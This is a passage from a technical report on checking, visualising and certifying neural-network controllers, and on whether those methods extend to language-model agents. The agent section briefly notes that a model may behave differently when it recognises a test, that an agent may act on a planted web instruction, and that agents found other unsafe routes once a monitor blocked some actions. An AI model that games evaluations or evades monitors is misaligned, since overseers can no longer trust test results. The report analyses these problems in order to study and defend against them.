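The tool can also scale everything by the largest value. A predicted reward of 80 then becomes 80/1,500, or about 5 per cent of the full scale, and the differences between good actions almost disappear. It would be better to keep the narrow range and give values outside it their own colour.

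On a linear colour scale from 0 to 1, crash probabilities of 0.001 and 0.02 look almost the same, although the second is 20 times as high. A logarithmic scale separates them, but it can't show zero. If a cell had no crashes in 18,445 runs, the map could show the upper bound on its crash probability, about 0.00016 at 95 per cent confidence. If the system has to meet a safety limit, the colour should change clearly at that limit.

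Some colour scales also create false boundaries. In a rainbow scale, equal steps in the numbers don't look equally large, so a gradual change can look sudden. Groß and colleagues use scales designed to avoid this.

Three-dimensional drawings bring further problems. In TraceVis, a tall box can hide a shorter one behind it, so the analyst should also look at the flat version of the map. When the Q-Glyph tool stacks the symbols of several networks, neighbouring symbols with similar colours seem to merge. Groß and colleagues added shading to separate them, but users still found the stacks more difficult than most other parts of the tool.

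### Averages and counts

Combining many results into one colour can hide a serious failure. Suppose a map averages the crash probability in each cell over 25 starting velocities. If the car always crashes at one velocity and never at the others, the average is 0.04, and the cell looks fairly safe. Showing the highest value beside the average would reveal the failure.

Counts can also mislead. The tool for Racetrack with traffic colours each cell by the number of critical states recorded there. A busy junction might have ten critical states in 1,000 visits, while a side street has five in five visits. The junction gets the colour for the higher count, although the side street is far more dangerous for a car that enters it. The map should show the proportion of visits that were critical. It should also show the number of visits, because five are too few for a reliable estimate.

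Views that emphasise common behaviour make rare failures hard to see. One TraceVis view draws more frequent moves as higher arrows, so a path to a crash that occurs once in 1,000 runs is almost flat. TraceVis can also sort runs by outcome, which groups the crashes together however rare they are.

A picture cannot show a failure that is missing from the data. If the crash probability is one in 100,000, there is an 83 per cent chance that 18,445 runs contain no crash. Finding such a failure takes more runs, a targeted search or a proof.

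### Where people look and how sure they are

An analyst can open only a small share of the recorded runs. If 5 per cent of runs end in a crash and the analyst opens ten at random, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of them ends in a crash. People also don't choose at random, and may open the runs that look interesting or those in places where they already expect trouble.

A tool could counter this by showing some of the worst runs and some random ones before the analyst starts to explore. It could also record which cells and velocities the analyst has inspected, and mark the rest on the map. A colleague reviewing the work would then see, for example, that nobody had looked at cars that start fast.

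Siu and colleagues found a readiness to accept, which could also affect how people judge pictures. Someone who expects a network to be safe may stop after a few good runs, as the participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan. This is only a guess, but as a simple precaution, a manager can give the analyst two networks and ask which one crashes more often, and where, instead of asking whether one network is safe.

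People may also become more confident than their answers justify. The studies of pictures above measure how often people were right, or how much they liked the tool, but not whether they knew when they were wrong. Good ratings can't replace that measurement, since Siu and colleagues' participants preferred the English text but did no better with it.

Researchers could measure overconfidence by asking analysts to estimate crash probabilities before the tool reveals them. For each probability, an analyst would give a range that should contain the answer nine times out of ten. An analyst whose ranges contain it only half the time is overconfident. Comparing analysts who see the picture with those who don't would show whether it makes overconfidence worse. Showing analysts their own results might help them correct it.

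### Systems without a natural map

A map that suits the basic Racetrack works less well with traffic, because the same cell and velocity can be safe or deadly depending on the other cars. Gros and colleagues write that it is "very unclear" how to extend the earlier maps of crash probabilities and Q-values to traffic.

Their own tool combines all the traffic situations in a cell into one symbol. The analyst can filter the situations by the car's velocity, the number of other cars in view or the distance to a wall. They expect to need better filters, because the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of cars.

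Another option, which Groß and colleagues suggest for systems with several vehicles, is to compress many variables into two or three and draw those. The danger is that states with very different prospects can end up side by side. Time to collision, the number of steps until a crash if nothing changes its velocity, is a simple example of such a summary. Take two cars in a lane too narrow for swerving, and assume that braking always works and reduces the speed by one cell per step:

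- One car moves at one cell per step towards an obstacle two cells ahead. It would crash in the second step, but it can stop at once.
- The other moves at four cells per step towards an obstacle five cells ahead. It would also crash in the second step. If it brakes as hard as possible, it moves three cells and then two, and hits the obstacle anyway.

A picture that arranged states only by time to collision would put both cars in the same place. The analyst therefore needs to see the original variables of any state in the picture, as the traffic tool allows. The analyst should also run the network from several states in a cluster before treating the cluster as one kind of situation.

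Such a cluster is harder to specify for a verifier than a region of a track, because a neat circle on a compressed picture may correspond to a scattered set of inputs with no simple description. One solution is to find a rule in the original variables that roughly matches the cluster, such as "speed above 3 and another car within five cells", and verify the network for every state that satisfies the rule. The proof may then cover some states outside the circle and miss some inside it.

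## What would analysts and certifiers need from a combined workflow?

Analysts need to move quickly from a picture to a single run, and then to a precise question that a verifier can answer. Certifiers need acceptance limits that nobody changed after seeing the results, and evidence that others can reproduce. No existing tool meets both sets of needs. In aviation, the regulator has studied formal proofs about networks with interest, but its first rules for machine learning will not cover networks trained the way the Racetrack networks were.

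The workflow below has eight steps. It combines methods from separate research groups. It is not an established standard, and nobody seems to have carried out all of it.

### One defect from start to finish

The engineers and the certifier first need to agree on the model, the properties and the limits. Suppose a Racetrack map contains a straight one cell wide that ends at a wall in column 20, where the car has to stop before turning. The car may enter the straight anywhere from column 10 to column 15, at a speed of 1 or 2 columns per step, which gives 12 starting states. Accelerations fail one time in five. The engineers and the certifier agree that the car may hit the wall in at most 5 per cent of runs from each starting state. They also set a minimum probability of reaching the goal, because otherwise a car that never moves would pass.

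At this point they can check whether the limit is achievable. The safest policy on this straight is to brake at every step. A car that does so from column 15 at speed 2 still crashes with probability 0.048. From column 16 the probability is 0.078, so no network could meet the limit there.

Next, the engineers run the checks. The network has a defect: at speed 2, it keeps its speed in columns 14 and 15, although it brakes everywhere else. For cars that enter at speed 2, the crash probabilities are:

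| Column | This network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 11 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 12 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 13 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| 14 | 0.078 | 0.016 |
| 15 | 0.232 | 0.048 |

At speed 1, every value is below 0.001. Two of the 12 states therefore break the limit. The average over all 12 is 0.032, so engineers who chose the limit after seeing these numbers could have applied it to the average and passed.

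The third step is to look at the overview. Twelve numbers fit in a table, but a whole map has thousands. Colouring the map shows that the failures lie together at the end of one straight. If the map also shows the best possible values, the analyst can see that column 13 meets the limit but is nearly five times as dangerous as it needs to be.

The analyst then opens some runs from column 15. In all of them the car moves to column 17 without slowing down. A failed acceleration would look the same, so each run must record the network's choice as well as the car's position. In these runs the network always chose to keep the car's speed constant.

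In the fifth step, the analyst turns this suspicion into a formal query: does the network always brake when the car moves at speed 2 towards a wall with four or five free cells in between? The query covers every straight on the map, including places that no sampled run reached at that speed. In Racetrack, a program can answer it by listing the states. If positions were continuous, the analyst would need a network verifier.

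The engineers could now retrain the network with more episodes that start in columns 14 and 15. They could also add a shield that forces the car to brake there. With the shield, the crash probabilities fall to the lowest possible values, and column 15 just meets the limit at 0.048.

The engineers rerun the checks to confirm this, but sampling with the usual margin of 0.01 can't do so, because the true value could be as high as 0.058 when the estimate is 0.048. A margin of 0.001 would take about 174,000 runs. An exact calculation is immediate on such a small straight, but if accelerations fail 20.5 per cent of the time instead of 20, the crash probability rises to 0.0503 and exceeds the limit. Measuring the failure rate on a real road to within half a percentage point would take about 24,600 attempts.

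A better solution is to bar cars from entering in column 15 at speed 2. The highest crash probability is then 0.016, from column 14, and it would be only 0.031 if a quarter of all accelerations failed. The engineers now have to show only that the failure rate is below 25 per cent. If the true rate is 20 per cent, about 250 attempts are enough, a hundredth of the earlier number.

This solution changes the conditions of use after the results are known, so the certifier has to agree to it. Another part of the system also has to ensure that the car never enters the straight at that position and speed.

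Finally, the engineers record the evidence, including the first set of results, which failed. The table shows how much of this sequence existing tools support:

| Step | What exists | What nobody seems to have built |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the model, properties and limits | modelling languages for MDPs; Vehicle for properties of the network | one specification that every tool can read |
| Run the checks | DSMC tools, COOL-MC, network verifiers | a common format for their results |
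| Inspect the overview | TraceVis, for Racetrack | a similar tool for neural policies in general |
| Open the traces | TraceVis, for Racetrack | a similar tool for neural policies in general |
| Write a formal query | nothing beyond writing it by hand | a link from a region on the picture to a verifier |
| Repair or restrict the network | retraining guided by DSMC; shields and monitors | a way to predict what retraining will make worse |
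| Rerun the checks | each tool can repeat its own; Vehicle detects a changed network file | a program that finds every outdated result across tools |
| Record the evidence | ScenicProver, which generates assurance cases | a record of what people inspected and concluded |

### What the analyst needs

Analysts ask many questions, most of which turn up nothing useful, so a quick estimate is usually more useful to them than a precise one that takes longer. Suppose a run on the straight takes five steps and each call to the network takes a millisecond. The analyst can then map all 12 states in 24 seconds, using 400 runs from each. The estimate for column 15 is accurate to within about four percentage points, which is enough to see that 23 per cent exceeds a limit of 5 per cent. The usual DSMC setting of 18,445 runs per state would take 18 minutes.

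The analyst also needs links between the picture, the run and the query, because copying numbers by hand can lead to mistakes. For example, from column 15 there are four free cells ahead, but the wall is five columns away. An analyst who enters "four or five" as the distance to the wall gets a query about columns 15 and 16, and misses the defect in column 14. If the engineers then repaired only column 15, the verifier would report that the property holds, even though the defect in column 14 remained. A tool that took the network's inputs directly from the recorded run would prevent this mistake.

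Analysts should be free to follow a hunch without justifying it, but the certifier can be misled if they see only the successes. Suppose that a check wrongly passes a bad network 5 per cent of the time. If engineers retrain ten times and all ten networks are bad, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. A certifier who sees only that pass cannot tell how many other checks failed. The tool should therefore log every check, including those the analyst has forgotten.

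### What the certifier needs

Certifiers work from written requirements. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes how engineers usually connect each function of aircraft software to a documented requirement, show by testing that the software meets it, and examine what happens with failed equipment, invalid inputs and poor sensor data. For a trained model, they also have to establish its limits, such as column 15 at speed 2, and identify the situations in which confidence in it falls.

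The certifier has to know exactly which network the evidence is about. A digital fingerprint identifies the network file, but the same file can behave differently with different conversion software or on hardware that rounds differently. If the predicted rewards for two accelerations are 80 and 79.99999, a rounding error can change which one the network chooses, which can change the rest of the run. The record should identify all the software between the sensor and the steering, and the processor it runs on.

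Testers of ordinary software measure coverage by how much of the code their tests have executed. This measure is less useful for a neural network, because a single input runs through nearly all of its code. It is more useful to measure coverage by situation. For each part of the map and each speed, analysts can record whether they have a proof, an estimate with a margin of error, or no evidence. The map should also show those margins.

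Certifiers also need someone independent to repeat the work. Two teams that each estimate the same probability to within 0.01 can differ by up to 0.02 without either having made a mistake, so they should agree beforehand on how large a difference counts as a failure to reproduce the result. An exact calculation or a proof is easier to reproduce, because the verdict should be the same every time.

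Retraining needs its own rule. Engineers who have analysed the components separately need to repeat the work only for those that changed, as Vin and colleagues point out. On the straight, the following would survive retraining:

- the limits and the model of the road
- the measurements of how often accelerations fail
- the calculation that a car which always brakes crashes in at most 1.6 per cent of runs.

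The analyst would have to redo the crash estimates, the maps and the query about braking for the new network, along with any conclusions drawn from them. The shield still forces the car to brake in columns 14 and 15, but it does nothing in the other columns, where the new network might have a defect that the old one lacked. Rerunning the old failures is a good first test because it is quick. Passing doesn't show that the network is safe, since more training made one of the DSMC team's networks worse in an area where it had been better.

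A certifier can't accept a map that shows no bad patches as proof that there are no failures. The answer to a formal query that came from the map is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on who looked at the map.

### Aviation rules in late 2026

Aviation has accepted formal proofs about ordinary software for years. In 2011, the standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe published DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. It lets engineers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis if they justify the method's soundness and each assumption. They still have to run some tests on the real hardware. Network verifiers would have difficulty meeting the soundness requirement because, as Szász and colleagues showed, a verifier can be sound for exact arithmetic but wrong about the network as it actually runs.

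DO-178C also relies on tracing code back to requirements. That doesn't work for a trained network, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, are writing a standard to address this problem, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the standard's seventh draft, describes a performance-based approach. Engineers set thresholds for a model's performance and acceptable errors, and they have to produce more evidence when a failure would be more serious.

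The draft treats a model and the data processing it needs as a single unit. This helps with the embedding gap, because the conversion from metres to the numbers the network uses is then part of what is assessed.

The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before use. It will exclude software above assurance level C, on a scale from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. It will also exclude human factors, which leaves little room for questions about how people read visualisations.

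A Racetrack network trained by Q-learning would be excluded, because Q-learning is a kind of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), which the committee has left for a second issue. The ACAS Xu networks might qualify by their training, since engineers trained them to reproduce an existing table of scores. But a failure to avoid a collision may be too serious for level C, depending on the aircraft. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a failure that requires level A in a large passenger aircraft may require only level C in many small ones.

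The standard is late. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The August 2025 presentation gave June 2026 as the publication date, and the annual report moved that date to the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The standard doesn't seem to have appeared by early October.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the regulation that this standard would support. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and covers AI that assists people or works with them. It cites the draft of ED-324, and EUROCAE hopes that authorities will recognise the finished standard as a means of compliance (an accepted way to show that a product meets the rules). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*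 reports that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's (2026) *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that, as of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet issued the second proposal or its response to comments on the first.

Reinforcement learning has so far appeared only in EASA's guidance. The agency publishes concept papers to prepare for its rules, and EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning in a draft of the third issue. The draft also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Comments on it closed on 12 August 2026. A company that wanted to certify an aircraft controller trained by reinforcement learning would therefore have draft guidance to work from, but no finished standard.

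### Cars and the EU AI Act

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It calls for a structured argument, with evidence, that the AI system is safe enough. ISO/IEC is also drafting a more general technical specification, 42119-3. The draft presents formal methods, simulation and evaluation as ways to analyse AI systems that complement testing.

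Several of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems match the certifier's needs. Under Article 9, providers must test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds that they set in advance. Under Article 43, a substantially changed system needs a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article mentions interpretation tools, which could include pictures. But the overseers watch the system in use, whereas an analyst with TraceVis studies the network before anyone approves it. The analyst's maps could still help train the overseers, for example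 by showing them where the car needs watching.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. They don't apply directly to aircraft or cars, but the EU has to take them into account when it writes rules under its aviation and vehicle laws. EASA's proposal is the aviation part of that work.

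Formal methods have a recognised place in DO-333 and in the ISO/IEC draft. Pictures of a network's behaviour don't seem to have one in any of these documents. An analyst could use the pictures to find problems, but would have to turn the findings into tests, estimates or proofs before they were of much use as evidence.

### Trials with regulators

EASA and Collins Aerospace, a manufacturer of aircraft systems, have tried out formal methods on a network and published the results in April 2023 in *IPC Project ForMuLA*. The network estimates how much longer a bearing will last, and ground staff use the estimate to plan maintenance. VNN-COMP has a benchmark of the same kind.

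The project examined whether formal methods could provide evidence for three things:

- Stability: a small change in the readings should cause only a small change in the estimate.
- Robustness: the network should behave acceptably near the edge of the conditions it was designed for.
- Intended behaviour: for example, signs of more wear should not lead to a longer estimate.

Collins Aerospace (2023) compares the second of these to the tests with abnormal inputs that DO-178C already requires. In the Racetrack example, a car entering in column 15 at speed 2 would be such a case.

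The partners concluded that some formal methods are an efficient way to meet objectives in EASA's concept paper. This is encouraging because a regulator took part in the work. But Collins had an interest in the result, since one of its stated goals was to position itself as a technology leader in the area. The application was also easy for a certifier. The network's output doesn't change its next input within seconds, as it does in a car, and a mechanic can inspect a bearing before anything breaks.

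EASA went further with a research project called MLEAP. In its interim findings, EASA chose three test cases: converting air traffic controllers' speech to text, inspecting aircraft with cameras, and avoiding collisions between drones using ACAS Xu. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* recommends methods and tools for the agency's W-shaped learning process, in which engineers verify the trained model first and then the version that runs on the final device. Verifying both is a sensible response to the problems with rounding and conversion.

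*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes how researchers assembled more of the workflow for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. They verified both the networks that interpret sonar images and parts of the closed loop, used simulation to validate their models, added monitors for use during missions, and diagrammed the safety argument. The report still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem.

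None of these projects seems to have asked a certifier to judge a network from maps or recorded runs.

### Putting the evidence together

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides one main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The underwater vehicle researchers used Goal Structuring Notation, which draws claims and evidence as a tree, and bowtie diagrams, which place a hazard between its causes and its consequences.

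For the straight, the main claim is that the car hits the wall in at most 5 per cent of runs from each of the 11 states in which it may still enter. It depends on five smaller claims:

- The network and its shield always brake on the straight at speed 1 or 2. A program has checked all 20 combinations of column and speed.
- A car that always brakes hits the wall in at most 3.1 per cent of runs, provided that no more than a quarter of accelerations fail. This is an exact calculation.
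- No more than a quarter of accelerations fail. This is an estimate from about 250 attempts, with 95 per cent confidence.
- The car never enters in column 15 at speed 2. This is a contract that another part of the system has to meet.
- Nothing else on the straight can cause a crash. This is an analyst's judgement after looking at maps and runs.

Writing this down lets a reader see which parts of the argument are weak. For example, the proof about braking contributes nothing if the car enters the straight too fast, and a better verifier wouldn't help with that. NASA (2024) lists the evidence that such a case would need for machine-learnt components in aircraft, and ScenicProver can generate parts of a case automatically.

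Critics object that people write assurance cases to persuade. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned in 2011 that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft is a well-known example. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they had treated the safety case as paperwork.

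Defenders reply that the fault lay in how people wrote and reviewed the case. Haddon-Cave himself wanted safety cases kept but made shorter and focused on risks, and he suggested calling them "risk cases". Other proposals have a second team list every reason a claim might be false and require the first team to answer each one.

Formal methods support this reply only in part. If the limits were fixed in advance and a program checked the proof, there is less room to present a bad result as a good one. But a verifier can't check a claim that rests on someone's judgement. For example, if a second car has stopped in column 18, the cars could collide even though the claims about braking, the road and the entry speed are all true. The only false claim would be the analyst's claim that nothing else on the straight can cause a crash, which no program has checked.

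The second team would therefore get more use out of a visual tool than the authors would. The authors can always find a map that looks reassuring. The second team would look for a run that ends badly and that the case doesn't explain. One such run would be enough to send the case back, whichever pictures the authors had chosen.

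## Can the same approach be applied to language models and AI agents?

Parts of the approach can be applied to AI agents. Engineers can run an agent many times and count its failures, and they can check its actions against precise rules. But nobody can verify the large language model at its centre, and most agents work in environments that nobody has modelled.

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. An AI agent connects such a model to tools, memory and ordinary software. The model writes a request, such as "run the tests", the software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. This is a closed loop in which the model outputs tool calls instead of accelerations.

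### Running an agent many times

Sampling requires only calls to the model, so the same method can be applied to models of any size, though larger ones need more computation. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) tried this on a well-known simulation of segregation, in which individuals on a grid move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. They gave one individual a language model, which reads a sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", and calls a tool to count that neighbour as similar or different.

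They first tested four sizes of the language model Qwen3.5. The versions with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters sometimes called the wrong tool or got stuck, while those with 4 and 9 billion passed every test.

Statistical model checking then sampled 20 runs with the language model and 20 without. The runs without it took about 2 seconds in total, and those with it took 8,917 seconds, about two and a half hours. At that speed, the 18,445 runs of the usual DSMC setting would take 95 days on the same machine.

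The language model made no detectable difference to the share of satisfied individuals. But the grid holds about 320 individuals, so each one directly changes that share by only 0.3 percentage points, while the confidence intervals could be 10 points wide. The experiment shows that the method works on a system that includes a language model, but it could hardly have detected a language model that performed badly.

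Coding agents are easier to test realistically than cars, because engineers can run them on a copy of the real software instead of a simulator. For an agent that negotiates with customers, engineers would also have to simulate the customers.

### Where the method breaks down

The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition have at most 76,000 parameters, and the winner proved robustness to tiny colour changes for only 123 of 200 queries. Other researchers may have verified larger transformers, but even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which is small enough to run on a laptop, has more than 50,000 times as many parameters as the competition's largest. Even with faster verifiers, we would learn little about what an agent will do over a long task by proving that small changes to an input don't matter.

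The number of possible states is also a problem. A Racetrack state has four numbers, whereas a language model's next output can depend on all the text it has received so far. With 100,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of just 100 tokens. *AgentAssay* (2026), which presents a testing tool for agents, describes an explicit state space as infeasible for this reason and samples runs instead.

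Model checking also requires knowing which basic statements are true in each state. In an example from Manganaris and colleagues, one such statement is whether a robot is in the conference room, which is easy to decide. For an agent, it might be whether a customer has consented to something, and two people who read the same conversation could disagree.

People usually write an agent's rules in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them before a program can check them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified this step as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. Faulty translations usually still follow the grammar of the formal language, so a program accepts them without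 a warning. A human reviewer might accept them too, as people often did with faulty specifications in the capture-the-flag experiment.

Finally, a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A Racetrack network can't do this if it receives the same numbers in the simulator as in use. But a language model reads text, and a test can contain clues, such as an obviously invented company. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 runs when it recognises a test and once in 50 runs otherwise. If it recognises every test, even a million test runs will give an estimated failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, because more runs reduce the sampling error but not this bias.

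### Markov models learned from logs

One way to get a manageable set of states is to learn a small model from an agent's logs and check that. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, does this while the agent is running:

1. A developer defines a few states, such as "collecting information" and "trying to fix the bug", and lists the agent's tools as actions.
2. The software records each tool call and the state that follows.
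3. It estimates the probabilities of an MDP from these counts.
4. The model checker Storm calculates quantities such as the highest probability of success and the lowest expected number of steps.

Koohestani illustrates the idea with RepairAgent, an agent that fixes bugs using 14 tools. A high expected number of steps could show that the agent is repeating steps without making progress. The work is a proof of concept and doesn't measure how accurate the predictions are.

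*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written states with a decision tree learned from the logs. At each point, the tree splits the recorded situations using the yes/no question that makes the agent's next tool most predictable. For example, if an agent reads files in half the situations and writes them in the other half, but writes only when it has a finished draft and always does so then, the question "does it have a finished draft?" removes all uncertainty about its next tool.

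A tree that predicts an agent's next tool can merge situations that a safety analyst needs to keep apart. Suppose a careless agent always submits its code, whether or not the tests have passed. The test results don't help predict the next tool, so the tree doesn't split on them, and the model loses the distinction that shows the agent is careless.

The team tested the tool on 1,000 ordinary traces and 1,000 with artificial anomalies, all from simple file operations. It detected unusual trace lengths and ratios of reads to writes, but raised many false alarms for the ratios. The team expects to reduce these by splitting states further whenever a counterexample doesn't match the logs, as in predicate abstraction, but hasn't built this yet.

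Both tools also calculate best cases, which are easy to misread. Take an agent that has written a patch and can either test it or submit it untested. Suppose the logs contain 400 such situations:

- It tested the patch 100 times, and 10 of those runs failed.
- It submitted the patch untested 300 times, and 150 of those runs failed.

The agent failed 40 per cent of the time, but the minimum failure probability in the MDP is 10 per cent, because the model checker assumes that the agent always makes the better choice. Koohestani and colleagues suggest a warning when this minimum is high. This makes sense because the agent would then fail often even if it made the best choices. But a low minimum doesn't show that the agent is safe. To assess safety, engineers need the maximum (50 per cent here), or a Markov chain in which the agent chooses each tool as often as it did in the logs.

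### Predicting trouble before it happens

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, learn a Markov chain of this kind. Before each step, their monitor looks up the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if it is below a threshold. They tested it on household tasks in a simulator, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. One rule was that the agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions:

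| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warns below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stops below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Warning the agent led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at 0.5. The strictest setting prevented most unsafe behaviour but left the task unfinished in at least 87 per cent of runs.

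Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. They calculated that they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs per household task to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chain's probabilities are within 0.1 of the true values. If an agent has passed through a state 30 times without a failure, the true failure rate there could still be almost 10 per cent.

The monitor was also tested on a driving system that contains neural networks but no language model. Its earliest warning, 38.66 seconds before a violation, came at a threshold of 0.7, where it also raised an alarm on every safe run. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios.

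Even with unlimited data, the chain can be wrong, because it assumes that only the current state matters. For example, an agent might read a false instruction on a web page in step 3 and act on it in step 12. If the states record only the current tool and whether the tests have passed, a run with the false instruction looks the same as a harmless one until step 12. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of states.

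### Rules for tool calls

Engineers can avoid modelling the whole agent if the surrounding software checks each tool call before carrying it out. This check can enforce a contract at the boundary between the language model and the ordinary code, whatever the model writes.

*VIGIL* (2026) presents a monitor for rules that depend on earlier steps. For the rule "validate a file before using it", the monitor identifies the file in the pending call, searches the recorded steps for a validation of that file, and blocks the call if it finds none. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) applies a similar method to parts of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, including consent and the right to erasure.

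Other researchers are working on combining such checks. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) connects several existing monitors to common agent software, but its tests so far cover only small workflows. When several agents work together, engineers can also write a formal protocol that sets when each agent acts. *TraceFix* (2026) uses a model checker's counterexamples to repair such protocols.

Some rules depend on a judgement that a program can get wrong, such as whether an email contains personal data. Suppose two detectors check each email, and one misses 1 per cent of the personal data and the other 2 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it in 0.02 per cent of cases. If both tend to miss it in the same emails, the figure could be as high as 1 per cent. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate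 upper bounds that hold however the mistakes are related. The bounds still depend on the detectors' error rates, which someone has to measure.

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't guarantee that an agent will complete its task safely and correctly. If a monitor catches 94 per cent of unsafe actions and an agent attempts ten unsafe actions in one task, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one gets through, assuming the misses are independent. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handle customer transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

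That result comes from a single study. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade for certainty, and expect further studies to produce substantially different figures. Their search also missed at least ten eligible studies, including AgentGuard.

### Drawing what agents did

People can't read every trace from a large group of agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during a cyber evaluation.

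Two recent tools prepare traces for diagnosis. *TraceSIR* (2026) shortens long passages of reasoning, code and tool output while keeping the steps in order. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) divides each trace into thoughts, actions and observations, then builds a graph of how early errors led to later ones. Both rely partly on language models. If a model omits the decisive step or connects the wrong events, the reader gets a clear but false explanation, so each item in the graph should link back to the original log.

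These tools explain individual runs, whereas TraceVis shows where thousands of runs go wrong. An agent has no track to draw, but a learned Markov model could be drawn instead. Each state would be a box coloured by the probability of failure from that state, with thicker arrows for more frequent moves between states. An analyst could select a box and open the runs that passed through it.

Much of the software for this already exists. AgentGuard writes its model in the language of the model checker PRISM, and PMC-VIS draws MDPs that PRISM can analyse. Nobody seems to have combined them. Koohestani's design includes a dashboard for a human overseer, but the prototype prints its results as text. Nobody seems to have published experiments on whether pictures of agent traces help people judge an agent, either.

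### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee requires a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier, which shows that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. Racetrack with exact model checking is a tiny example. The MDP is the world model, "at most 5 per cent of runs crash" is the specification, and COOL-MC can act as the verifier.

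A formal guarantee is attractive because it would cover situations that no test has reached. It would also make its assumptions explicit, so that others could examine them.

The main objection concerns the world model, which the definition requires to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. This is possible for a file system, where a deleted file is gone. It is harder if an agent sends emails and the specification is that nobody gets hurt. A cautious world model would have to allow for any reaction a reader might have, including violent ones, so no email would count as safe. A narrower model would need an accurate theory of how people respond to emails. Reachable sets involve the same trade-off, because covering more possibilities makes it harder to prove that a system is safe.

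Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needn't be complete, because the right level of detail depends on the specification and the use. For the rule "no payment above £100 without approval", the model only has to cover the payment software. This is a good reply for narrow rules, but ordinary checks on tool calls can already enforce many of them. The proposal would add the most for broad specifications about harm, where the world model is hardest to write.

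Learning the world model from data is an obvious way round this. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that a program can analyse formally. It cites early results on parts of the problem but is still a vision of future research. In the review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to rely on. For example, a model could predict 99.9 per cent of steps correctly but make most of its errors on the rare steps that lead to accidents. A planner might then choose those steps because the model wrongly predicts a good result.

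Two years after the proposal, the general version doesn't exist. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formal guarantees for the whole task of a language-model agent. The successes so far are for small controllers and narrow rules, but the lack of a general system isn't evidence that one is impossible.

### Keeping the language model out of the trusted part

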